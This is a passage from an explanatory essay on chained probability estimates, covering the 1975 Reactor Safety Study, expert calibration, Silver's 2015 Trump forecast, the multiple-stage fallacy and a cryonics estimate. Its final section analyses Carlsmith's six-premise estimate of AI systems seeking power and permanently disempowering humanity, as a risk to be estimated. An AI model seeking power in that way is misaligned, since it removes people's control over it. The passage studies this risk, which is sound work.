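The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, was one of the first attempts at such a sum. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, directed about 60 people for three years. No US commercial reactor of the type they studied had ever melted its core, so they had to calculate the chance of a meltdown from the chances of smaller failures.

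They began with event trees. An event tree starts with an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. In the study's simplified example, four things matter after the pipe breaks: electric power, emergency cooling, the systems that remove radioactive material from the air, and the containment building. Each can work or fail, which gives 16 sequences, but about half drop out because the other systems can't work without power. The chance of each remaining sequence is a conjunctive estimate.

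The failure chances in an event tree mostly come from fault trees, which work backward from a failure to its causes. For example, the safety systems need alternating current to run and direct current to switch them on, so losing either disables them. If each has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of losing at least one is almost exactly 0.2%. Alternating current can come from the grid or from the plant's diesel generators, so it fails only if both do. The analyst continues until the tree reaches parts with failure records, such as pumps and valves.

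One of the more important sequences starts when the plant loses power from the grid, which happened about 0.2 times a year. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel still gives off heat. The backup water supply then has a 0.015% chance of failing, and there is a 20% chance that grid power won't return within about an hour:

0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006

That is six core melts per million reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year. An engineer who guessed these three numbers with g = 0.7 would get about 160 per million, which is 26 times too high.

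The table shows the study's estimates for several kinds of accident at a pressurized-water reactor, one of the two types it covered.

| Starting event | Times it happens per million reactor-years | Core melts per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Large pipe break (over 6 inches) | 100 | 3 |
| Medium break (2 to 6 inches) | 300 | 6 |
| Small break (½ to 2 inches) | 1,000 | 20 |
| Loss of grid power | 200,000 | 6 |
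| Failure of two valves in a row | 4 | 4 |
| Rupture of the reactor vessel | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For both reactor types together, the study arrived at about 50 core melts per million reactor-years, or 1 in 20,000.

### Failure records and their ranges

Reactors had not run long enough to show how often most of their parts fail. Rasmussen's team therefore relied mainly on records from other industries, such as coal-fired power stations and chemical plants, and specialists raised the rates for parts that had to work in radiation or hot steam. Compression is less of a danger with these records than with guesses, because a count of failed valves doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to give a low probability.

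The team still had to use judgment where the records were insufficient. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), which the NRC had ordered, defended this by noting that racetrack odds also come from experienced people's judgment and agree remarkably well with the results of races. But racetrack odds are least accurate for longshots, and reactor analysts deal almost entirely with very unlikely events.

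Each failure rate had a range, which usually spanned a factor of 10 or 100 and in a few cases 1,000. The team assumed that rates followed a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. A computer drew a random value for each part, calculated the chance that the whole system would fail, and repeated this many times to get a range for the system. The study gave its final results an uncertainty of a factor of five either way, which puts the core-melt rate between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000.

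The study reported medians, and Lewis and colleagues note that some readers mistook them for means. In a log-normal distribution the mean is higher than the median, because a rate ten times the median raises the average far more than a rate a tenth of the median lowers it. If the factor-of-five range covers 90% of the possibilities, a median of 1 in 20,000 implies a mean of about 1 in 12,000. If the range should have been a factor of 20 either way, the mean is about 1 in 3,800. The expected number of accidents depends on the mean, so a range that is too narrow makes that number too low.

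### Failures that share a cause

Suppose a plant has two pumps, each with a 1% chance of failing, and needs only one of them. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01%. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a bad repair, the chance is about 0.11%. An engineer who overlooked the shared cause but raised each 1% to 3.9%, out of reluctance to give an extreme probability, would get 0.15%, which is nearly right because the two mistakes almost cancel.

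Rasmussen's team knew about this problem and spent much of its effort on it. The backup water supply, for example, is almost four times as likely to fail when grid power is lost, because its electric pumps then depend on the diesel generators. At the plant in the study, two reactors shared one of those generators. Without adjusting for the higher chance of failure, the team would have estimated 1.6 core melts per million reactor-years for the loss-of-power sequence instead of six.

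When the team couldn't trace a shared cause, it used a shortcut that Lewis and colleagues thought indefensible, writing that its arbitrariness "boggles the mind". Their example was the chance that three neighboring control rods, which shut the reactor down, all fail. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, so if their failures are independent, the chance is one in a trillion, which was the lower limit. For the upper limit, the team assumed that when one rod fails, there is a 1% chance that they all do, which gives one in a million. The team then used the geometric mean of the two limits, one in a billion. Their ordinary average is about one in two million, or 500 times higher.

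This error is the reverse of compression. The lower limit assumed that the rods were fully independent, which nobody believed, so it was absurdly small and pulled the answer toward zero. The estimate for the whole shutdown system was probably also too low. A US-designed reactor in Germany had failed a test of its shutdown system, and from that one failure in 659 reactor-years, Lewis and colleagues derived a failure chance four to five times the study's estimate.

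### Whether the total was too high

Lewis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. Regulators' habit of making cautious assumptions, among other things, had pushed it up. The study also gave little credit to operators who improvise during an accident, as they did in a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Missing accident sequences and shared causes of failure had pushed the estimate down. Lewis and colleagues were certain only that the stated uncertainty was too small, though they couldn't say by how much.

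Lewis and colleagues also found a step that compressed the results directly. The study sorted accidents by how much radioactivity they would release, then added 10% of each category's probability to the categories on either side, in case some releases were larger or smaller than estimated. This raised one category's probability from no more than about one in a million to six in a million. They called the procedure "plain wrong", although its effect on the overall risk was small.

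In response, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, the NRC also said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. The industry thought the study was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, though it agreed that the ranges were too narrow.

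In March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a valve stuck open and operators cut back the emergency cooling. By then, US power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2.5%. The study deserves some credit for identifying small leaks and human error as major sources of risk. Months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was not paying enough attention to these risks.

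*WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology*, compared the study with operating experience and still concluded that the study's core-melt probability couldn't be an underestimate. Some of the paper's data came from US Navy reactors, and Lewis and colleagues had questioned whether the record of those reactors was relevant to power plants.

The record is now about ten times longer, with one core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years of US power reactor operation. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one core melt in that time is 22%, so the record is compatible with the study. But it is also compatible with true rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year. If the study's rate had been 12 times too high, the chance of even one core melt would have been about 2%.

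Worldwide, power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Five cores have melted in three accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The count would be higher if it included partial melting in some early reactors. At the study's rate, we would expect one core melt in that time, and the chance of three or more accidents would be 8% if they were independent. Chernobyl's reactor had a very different design, so the comparison is imperfect, but it doesn't suggest that the study's total was too high.

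### Missing branches

Later assessments suggest that the 1975 study overestimated some of the risks it analyzed in detail and badly underestimated some that it dismissed. The NRC published a draft update covering five plants in 1989 and a final version the next year. The five included the original study's two model plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. For failures that start inside the plant's own systems, the new mean estimate was about 1 in 25,000 at Surry. At Peach Bottom it was about 1 in 220,000, compared with an estimate of about 1 in 33,000 in 1975. Some of the drop may reflect safety improvements after Three Mile Island.

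Fires and earthquakes raised the estimates considerably. At Peach Bottom, the update put the chance of a core melt from fire at about 1 in 50,000, over four times the chance from internal failures. At Surry, the estimated chance from earthquakes was about 1 in 9,000 or 1 in 40,000, depending on which of two seismic forecasts the analysts used. The original study had put the risk from earthquakes at about 1 in 10 million and concluded that it didn't matter. Lewis and colleagues had already said they were unconvinced by that study's treatment of both hazards.

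An earlier poll shows how much estimates depend on which accidents people consider. In 1957 the NRC's predecessor asked experts about a sudden loss of coolant in which emergency cooling and the containment also fail. They put the chance at about one in a million per reactor-year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. That figure covers only one kind of accident. In the 1975 study, large pipe breaks accounted for only a small share of core melts, and small leaks accounted for many more.

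Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice missing branches in *Fault Trees*. They showed participants a fault tree of reasons a car might not start, with six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". On average, participants attributed 8% of failures to this last branch. Another group saw a tree without the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, to which the first group had attributed a total of 39%. The second group should therefore have attributed about 47% to "all other problems", but attributed only 14%. Professional mechanics made a similar mistake. Splitting one branch into two also made that kind of problem seem more likely, but adding detail had little effect.

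Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested several explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* and found that the main problem was people's failure to think of causes they can't see. Uncertainty about which causes belong in which category made the problem worse.

Fox and Clemen (2005) offered another explanation in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, arguing that people start by giving every category on the list an equal share and then adjust too little, as in Zihlmann's later model. They found this pattern even among leading experts in decision analysis, though it was weaker in people who knew more about a subject. But equal shares can't fully explain the car experiment. The shortened tree had four branches, so a pull toward equal shares could have lowered "all other problems" from 47% to 25%, but not to 14%. Participants must also have forgotten about the missing causes.

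These two effects push a sum of small risks in opposite directions. If an analyst lists a hundred rare failures and asks people to divide 100% among them and "no failure", the pull toward equal shares makes the total risk far too high. A rare failure left off the list gets almost no probability, which makes the total too low. Reactor analysts estimate each failure rate separately, so they are less exposed to the pull toward equal shares but fully exposed to the error from omitted failures.

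### How often experts' ranges miss

Lewis and colleagues thought that Rasmussen's ranges were too narrow, and experts in other fields also give ranges that are too narrow. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to measure this. For each uncertain quantity, experts give a median, a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Some of the questions are about quantities in the experts' own field whose true values the analyst already knows or will soon learn. If an expert is well calibrated, about one in ten of these true values should fall outside the range between the low and high values.

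Cooke's accuracy score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Suppose two experts each answer ten such questions. For the first, one true value falls below the range, one above it, and four on each side of the median within it, which gives a score of about 0.83. For the second, three fall below the range, three above it, and two on each side of the median within it, which gives a score of about 0.002. An expert can have four of the ten true values outside the range, two on each side, and still pass at the usual threshold of 0.05.

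Even so, most experts fail. In *Expert Elicitation* (2018), Colson and Cooke report that about seven in ten of the 320 experts in 33 studies scored below 0.05. Some of them probably gave medians that were consistently too high or too low, which also lowers the score. But a short test is easy to pass, so many of the experts who failed must have given ranges that missed far more than 10% of the true values. Members of the public who gave odds of 1,000,000 to 1 in the study of causes of death were similarly overconfident.

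Cooke's method weights each expert by their accuracy score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are. Experts whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff get no weight. In the example, the first expert would have several hundred times the second expert's weight if their ranges were equally narrow. The combined estimate is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

Weights chosen to fit a set of questions will naturally do well on those questions, so a fair test uses different ones. In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) set the weights using 80% of the questions in each study and tested them on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that multiplies accuracy by informativeness. An earlier, smaller test by Clemen (2008) had found no clear advantage.

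Whether Cooke's weights are better than equal weights depends on how much narrow ranges matter. On the new questions, Cooke's weights gave much more informative ranges than equal weights, but less well calibrated ones. That is a good trade for many purposes, but for a reactor, where the danger lies in values outside the range, the wider ranges from equal weights might be safer.

Good 5% to 95% ranges also don't guarantee good estimates of extremes. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) defines a forecast as tail calibrated if it correctly gives both the chance of exceeding a very high threshold and the distribution of how far beyond it the outcome goes. An engineer might be right that floods exceed a certain height in 5% of cases but wrong about how much higher they go. Ten or twenty questions reveal very little about this, because only one or two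 true values should fall outside the ranges.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A calculation can also fail because its theory is wrong, its model leaves something out, or someone made an arithmetic mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this possibility limits how much reassurance a tiny calculated risk can give. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

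P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, so the total risk is about 1,000 times the report's figure. If the calculated risk were 10%, the same chance of a flaw would hardly change the total.

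Ord and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence that flaws are common. One analysis of medical journals implied that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals got as much scrutiny as the best ones. In hospitals, where mistakes can kill, about 1 to 2% of doses are wrong. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. *Can We Trust PSA?* found that a standard technique used by fault-tree software to calculate results gave wrong answers in a significant proportion of cases.

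The main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One analysis put the risk from a collider on Long Island below two in a billion per year, but took about 30 steps to reach that figure. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes another analysis of the same collider. The analysts put the risk below 1 in 5,000 under one set of assumptions and called this "a comfortable margin of error", but changed the limit to 1 in 50,000 after the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out problems.

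One possible objection to Ord and colleagues is that a flawed argument could just as easily have overstated the risk. They answer that when the calculated risk is close to zero, the true figure can't be much lower. Another objection is that their reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They respond that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel.

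The argument also applies to their own paper, as they acknowledge. But even someone who gives the argument only a 10% chance of being right should raise a calculated risk of one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

The weakest point is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest term to estimate. Their example uses one in 1,000, which could be too high because people were unwilling to name a smaller number. If it were one in a million, the total risk would be only two in a billion. A flaw in a safety argument also isn't evidence of danger. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in the original case for collider safety, and after they fixed it, the estimated upper limit on the risk was lower.

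Ord and colleagues recommend independent arguments more than better arithmetic. A 2008 analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva gave three arguments for safety: any black holes would evaporate; they would probably lose their electric charge only if they could also evaporate; and, if both claims were wrong, the existence of long-lived stars ruled out dangerous black holes. The collider could be a threat only if all three arguments failed.

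The same reasoning changes the reactor study's estimate for a very deadly accident far more than its estimate for a core melt. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the core-melt calculation is badly flawed, and that the true rate is then ten times higher. The overall estimate rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 10,500, which is still within the study's own range. The study also put the chance of an accident that kills 3,300 people soon afterward at about one in a billion per reactor-year. If there is a 10% chance that this calculation is flawed, and the true figure is then one in a million, the estimate rises to about one in 10 million, which is 100 times higher.

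## The 2015 forecast that gave Trump a 2% chance of nomination

In August 2015, Donald Trump led the polls for the Republican presidential nomination, but Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave him a 2% chance of winning it. Silver's article, *Trump's Six Stages of Doom*, listed six stages Trump would have to survive: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire contests, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame in which party leaders might try to stop him. According to Arbital, Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage. Six 50% chances multiply to 1.6%, or about 2%.

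Trump won the nomination. In the Scientific American article *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*, Peter Bruce called the choice of six stages arbitrary. Four stages at 50% each would have given 6%, and seven would have given 0.8%.

Betting odds that month implied a higher chance than 2%. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the betting site Bovada had Trump at 7/1, odds at which a bet breaks even if his chance is 12.5%. That estimate is too high, because the implied chances of just seven candidates added up to 112%. Removing the excess leaves Trump with at most 11%, and bookmakers' odds often overstate the chances of longshots. Still, six stages with a 69% chance each multiply to 11%, while six with a 50% chance each multiply to 2%, so underestimating each stage by 19 points would be enough to turn 11% into 2%.

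Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, objected that every candidate faced similar hurdles. If each of the 17 had a 1.6% chance, the chances would add up to only 27%, although someone had to win. This shows that the method fails when applied to everyone, but not that 2% was wrong for Trump, because the other 16 could have shared the remaining 98%.

### Silver's own account

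In May 2016, Silver wrote, "We didn't just get unlucky" (quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*). He thought most of the problem might have been the lack of a statistical model, since the early forecasts were "educated guesses". Silver thought there was too little history to build one, since the modern nomination process dates only from 1972 (Morris, 2016, *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*).

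Silver also decided that the history he had couldn't justify such a low number. He had compared Trump with six or eight earlier candidates, all of whom lost. Adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, as in the rocket launch example, changes no wins in eight to 1/10 and no wins in six to 1/8. Silver's revised figure was 10 to 12%.

Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, doubted that Silver would have revised the original figure if Trump had lost. He wrote that the revised figure was high enough to reduce the embarrassment and low enough to stay credible. A reader of Wang's post pointed out that in a field of about 16 candidates, the starting assumption could have been 1/16 instead of 1/2. If that assumption is still given the weight of two imaginary cases, eight losses bring the estimate down to 1.25%, below the original forecast. Eight cases are too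 few to distinguish a 1% chance from a 10% chance.

Silver called his early forecasts overconfident. He had multiplied moderate probabilities for six stages, none above 50%, to get a 2% chance that Trump would win the nomination. That made him 98% confident that Trump would lose.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In March 2016, while the nomination was still undecided, Yudkowsky used Silver's forecast to illustrate the multiple-stage fallacy. He had previously called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", because people cite the conjunction fallacy to make a long list of stages look improbable. He described three faults.

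One mistake in chained estimates is failing to condition each probability on success at the earlier stages. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already won early contests and outlasted rivals. He argued that even people who know the rule may adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than living through it.

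Another is ignoring other routes. If an outcome can happen without one of the listed stages, the product leaves out part of its probability.

The last mistake is giving middling probabilities to every stage. The error grows with the number of stages, so a motivated skeptic will be tempted to add more. Yudkowsky thought the danger was greatest for people who had read about overconfidence, because they would hesitate to write 90%. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, gives the example of a claim with a 90% chance of being true, split into 24 parts. Each part needs a probability of 99.6%, and giving each a cautious 95% instead lowers the total to 29%. One speaker takes the need for such extreme probabilities as a clue that the parts aren't independent. Critics have also accused Joe Carlsmith of this fallacy in his six-premise estimate of AI catastrophe.

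### Why survival raises the later chances

A simple model shows how much conditioning can matter. Suppose a strong candidate has a 90% chance of passing each stage and a weak one has a 40% chance. At the start, a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the candidate is strong. The chance of passing any single stage, considered separately, is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50%

The forecaster could therefore assign 50% to each of the six stages. But strong candidates pass the first stage more often than weak ones, so a candidate who passes it has a 36% chance (0.18/0.50) of being strong. That candidate's chance of passing the second stage is then 58%, and the chance keeps rising with each further stage passed.

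| Stage | Chance that the candidate is strong, given success so far | Chance of passing this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 36% | 58% |
| 3 | 56% | 68% |
| 4 | 74% | 77% |
| 5 | 86% | 83% |
| 6 | 94% | 87% |

The probabilities in the last column multiply to 11%, seven times the 1.6% from six stages at 50% each. With the last column's probabilities, a candidate who has passed four stages has a 72% chance of passing the other two, compared with 25% if each stage is 50%.

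Once the candidate has survived two stages, the model gives a 38% chance of winning, while assuming a 50% chance of surviving each remaining stage gives 6%. Trump had reached roughly this point in January 2016, before anyone had voted, and Silver then put his chances at 12 or 13%. Later that month, odds at the betting exchange Betfair implied 34%, according to The Week's *Donald Trump is now the betting markets' favorite*. The model's inputs are invented, so its closeness to the betting odds doesn't confirm it.

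Surviving one stage can help a candidate survive the next, as well as being evidence of strength. Wang argued in *Did data journalism lose* that once Trump had lasted until January, the party's nomination rules tilted the contest toward him. Success can also make the next stage harder, as Bruce noted in Scientific American. For example, a front-runner might unite his opponents, which could lower the conditional probabilities.

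### The gap between 25% and 74%

When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four stages. The remaining two stages at 50% each would have given him a 25% chance of nomination, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky thought this must mean something like a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and an 80% chance of then winning the convention.

The markets broke down the chances differently. Rothschild's *The prediction markets were right about Tuesday's primaries* (2016) reported separate chances for a win on the convention's first ballot, which required a majority of delegates, and for a win at a contested convention. Athavaley's *Trump's probability of winning nomination drops* (2016) and HuffPost (2016) gave later figures. Where the sources don't give Trump's chance of winning on the first ballot, the table uses the chance that there would be no second ballot, because no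 other candidate had a real chance of winning on the first.

| Date in 2016 | Trump's total chance | First-ballot win | Win at a contested convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 15, before the day's primaries | 74% | 58% | 16% |
| March 15, after the primaries | 80% | 64% | 16% |
| April 1 (one market, PredictIt) | 44% | 31% | 13% |
| April 17 | 62% | 50% | 12% |

If Silver's last two stages meant winning a majority of delegates and then surviving the convention, they cover only a first-ballot win. In that case, 33 of the 49 points between 25% and 74% came from a higher chance of a first-ballot win, and 16 came from the chance of winning a contested convention, which he left out. Yudkowsky didn't think other routes had played a critical role in Silver's forecast, but on this reading they explain about a third of the gap. If Silver's delegate stage only required Trump to be ahead, the two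 stages already included a contested convention, and the whole gap came from the probabilities he gave them.

Ordinary compression explains little of the gap. With g = 0.7, Yudkowsky's 90% and 80% become 82% and 73%, which multiply to 60%. A forecaster would reach 25% only by ignoring nearly everything that had happened since August, or by writing 50% to mean "I don't know". Failure to condition therefore best explains most of the gap, although Silver's use of 50% at every stage could also mean that he never estimated the stages separately.

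But the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Traders knew how Trump had passed the first four stages, while Silver's 25% had to account for every way he might have passed them, including barely. Market prices also moved a lot. On April 1, the market chance of a first-ballot win was about 31%, close to what Silver's numbers implied, so the same comparison would have looked much less damaging that day.

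Trump won enough delegates, and there was no convention fight. Arbital treats this as an example of a listed stage that turned out to be unnecessary. The 50% estimate for the endgame could equally reflect a failure to condition on the earlier stages, because a candidate who already has a majority of delegates has far more than a 50% chance of surviving it.

### The cryonics estimate

Yudkowsky recommended never using this style of reasoning. The example he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" was *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), in which the blogger Jeff Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics companies freeze people after death in the hope that they can be revived later. Kaufman wanted to know whether this was worth about $300 a year. He listed the things that could go wrong and multiplied together the chances of avoiding each one.

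Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities were conditional. His probability that the cryonics company would go out of business, for instance, assumed that society hadn't collapsed first. He said he had also considered other routes, but gave physical revival, as opposed to scanning and simulating the brain, less than a 0.1% chance. He had wanted cryonics to work, and had decided before doing the calculation how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up.

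Kaufman conceded more of the criticism about middling probabilities. His first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they had a 75% chance of causing failure, which he later corrected. He also agreed that it is hard to fully imagine a surprising success. A reader of Yudkowsky's post explained why this matters. The reader calculated that Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, cryonics had probably become a large and successful industry, and revival would be likelier too. Adjusting some 30 probabilities for possibilities like this is daunting.

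The method doesn't always produce a tiny answer, though. In *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, Kaufman reported estimates from six people who used the same list of steps. Their odds of success ranged from 1:2 to 1:1,500, and the lowest were his own. He gave a 95% chance that current methods don't preserve enough of the brain, while the others gave between 0 and 60%. If he had used 35% for that step, as one of them did, his odds would have been about 1:115. That one extreme judgment explains much of his result, but his remaining steps still multiply to only about 1.3%, so middling numbers may also have contributed.

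Multiplying the stages is mathematically valid by the chain rule, but it improves on a direct guess only if people estimate the conditional probabilities well enough.

Kaufman's best evidence is that businesses often use the method to predict how many people who see an advertisement will buy the product. He says it works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can count how many of the people who reach each step go on to the next, so its rates are already conditional and nobody has to guess them. Someone forecasting whether cryonics will work or who will win a presidential nomination has no such counts.

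One participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters used the method "all the time" and didn't consider it inaccurate. This is some reason to doubt that the method is bound to fail, but it is one person's memory and includes no scores for forecasts made in other ways. The few laboratory tests of splitting questions are also inconclusive.

### What one surprise can show

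Someone who correctly gives each of 50 independent events a 2% chance has a 64% chance of seeing at least one happen, and critics will naturally pick out that forecast afterward.

Trump's nomination is still evidence against the forecaster. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that events this forecaster rates at 2% happen 2% of the time, and gives a 10% chance that they happen 12% of the time. The nomination is six times as likely if the 12% rate is correct, so the observer's trust in the forecaster should fall from 90% to 60%. If Trump had lost, it would have risen only to 91%.

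Waiting for a longer record of elections isn't practical. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated that a forecaster who picks the winner three times in four needs 24 presidential elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of outperforming someone flipping a coin. Distinguishing a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 89% from a rival who says 85% would take 2,588 years. Both calculations generously assume that the elections are independent.

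Trump's win also can't show which stage's estimate was too low, since an underestimate at any of the six would have lowered the product. It is more informative to update the forecasts for later stages as the earlier ones end, which shows whether a forecaster who gave the fifth stage 50% in August still gives it 50% after the candidate has passed the first four.

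## Carlsmith's six premises on AI catastrophe

Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from AI is a chain of six premises, each with a published probability. More than 30 other people have since given probabilities for some or all of these premises, so we can see where they disagree and how much of the disagreement could be explained by reluctance to give extreme probabilities.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, in this case by AI systems permanently taking power away from people. Carlsmith was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk.

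The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could do with power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

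| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
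| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** |
| **Probability stated for the whole** | **about 5%** | **1%** |

Carlsmith gave the third premise a 40% probability. He expected it to be very hard to give a system exactly the right goals, because developers select systems for their behavior and don't directly control their goals. But he also thought that a system only has to behave well in the situations it encounters, that testing should catch many problems, and that developers might have 50 years to make progress. On the fifth premise, he noted that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far short of the end of human control.

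Carlsmith was unsure of these numbers. When he used low and high values for every premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Raising the fifth premise from 40% to 78% would be enough on its own to bring the overall probability to 10%.

Carlsmith also anticipated most of the criticism. He warned that his estimate might have the three faults Yudkowsky described: not conditioning each premise adequately on the earlier ones, giving middling probabilities, and neglecting other routes to the same outcome. He also had reasons to think his figure was too high, because predictions this specific usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

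### The superforecasters' two totals

In 2022, the forecasting company Good Judgment had the report reviewed by 21 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. They first worked alone, then debated the questions on a shared platform, where others joined them. The table shows the medians of everyone's last forecasts as of May 2023.

The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's. For the last three, their product is 0.5% and his is 25%. Part of that gap comes from the sixth premise, that a future controlled by AI systems would be a bad one, which is largely a question of ethics rather than forecasting. With Carlsmith's 95% for that premise, the superforecasters' product for all six would be 0.5%.

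The forecasters' medians for the premises multiply to 0.2%, but their median for the whole is 1%. This gap can arise without anyone making a mistake, so it doesn't establish that splitting the question made the answer five times too low. The product of the medians can be higher or lower than the median of the forecasters' own products. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 90% and 10%, a second gives them 10% and 90%, and a third gives 50% to both. The medians are both 50%, which multiply to 25%, but the forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 25%, with a median of 9%. If the third forecaster instead gives 10% to both premises, the medians multiply to 1%, while the median product is still 9%.

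The product of the forecasters' median probabilities was three times their median stated total in the first round and a fifth of it in the last. The first-round medians for the six premises were 67.5%, 85%, 50%, 30%, 13.5% and 76.5%, which multiply to 0.9%, while the median stated total was 0.3%. Multiplying each forecaster's own six probabilities gave a median of about 0.14% in that round.

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters whether multiplying their probabilities for the premises gave a different answer from estimating the probability of catastrophe directly, and in which direction. Their first-round numbers suggest that few had a separate direct estimate. Of the 20 who gave a figure for every premise, about a dozen stated a total that matched the product almost exactly. But one forecaster whose probabilities multiply to 0.4% gave a total of 15%, and another whose probabilities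 multiply to 0.007% gave 5%. These two may have been thinking of catastrophes outside the six premises, or they may not have believed their own multiplication.

The superforecasters also answered two questions that form a much shorter chain. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that by 2200 a loss of control over it would cause human extinction or drastically limit humanity's future. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than ten times the product of the six premises. Having fewer steps may have raised the estimate, but the extra 130 years would also raise it, and AGI is defined differently from an APS system.

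### Soares's 77%

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) that Carlsmith's estimate of 5% was far too low. He used a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix, which merges the six premises into three: people can build APS systems by 2070, safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, and the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe. Soares gave these 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Carlsmith gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%.

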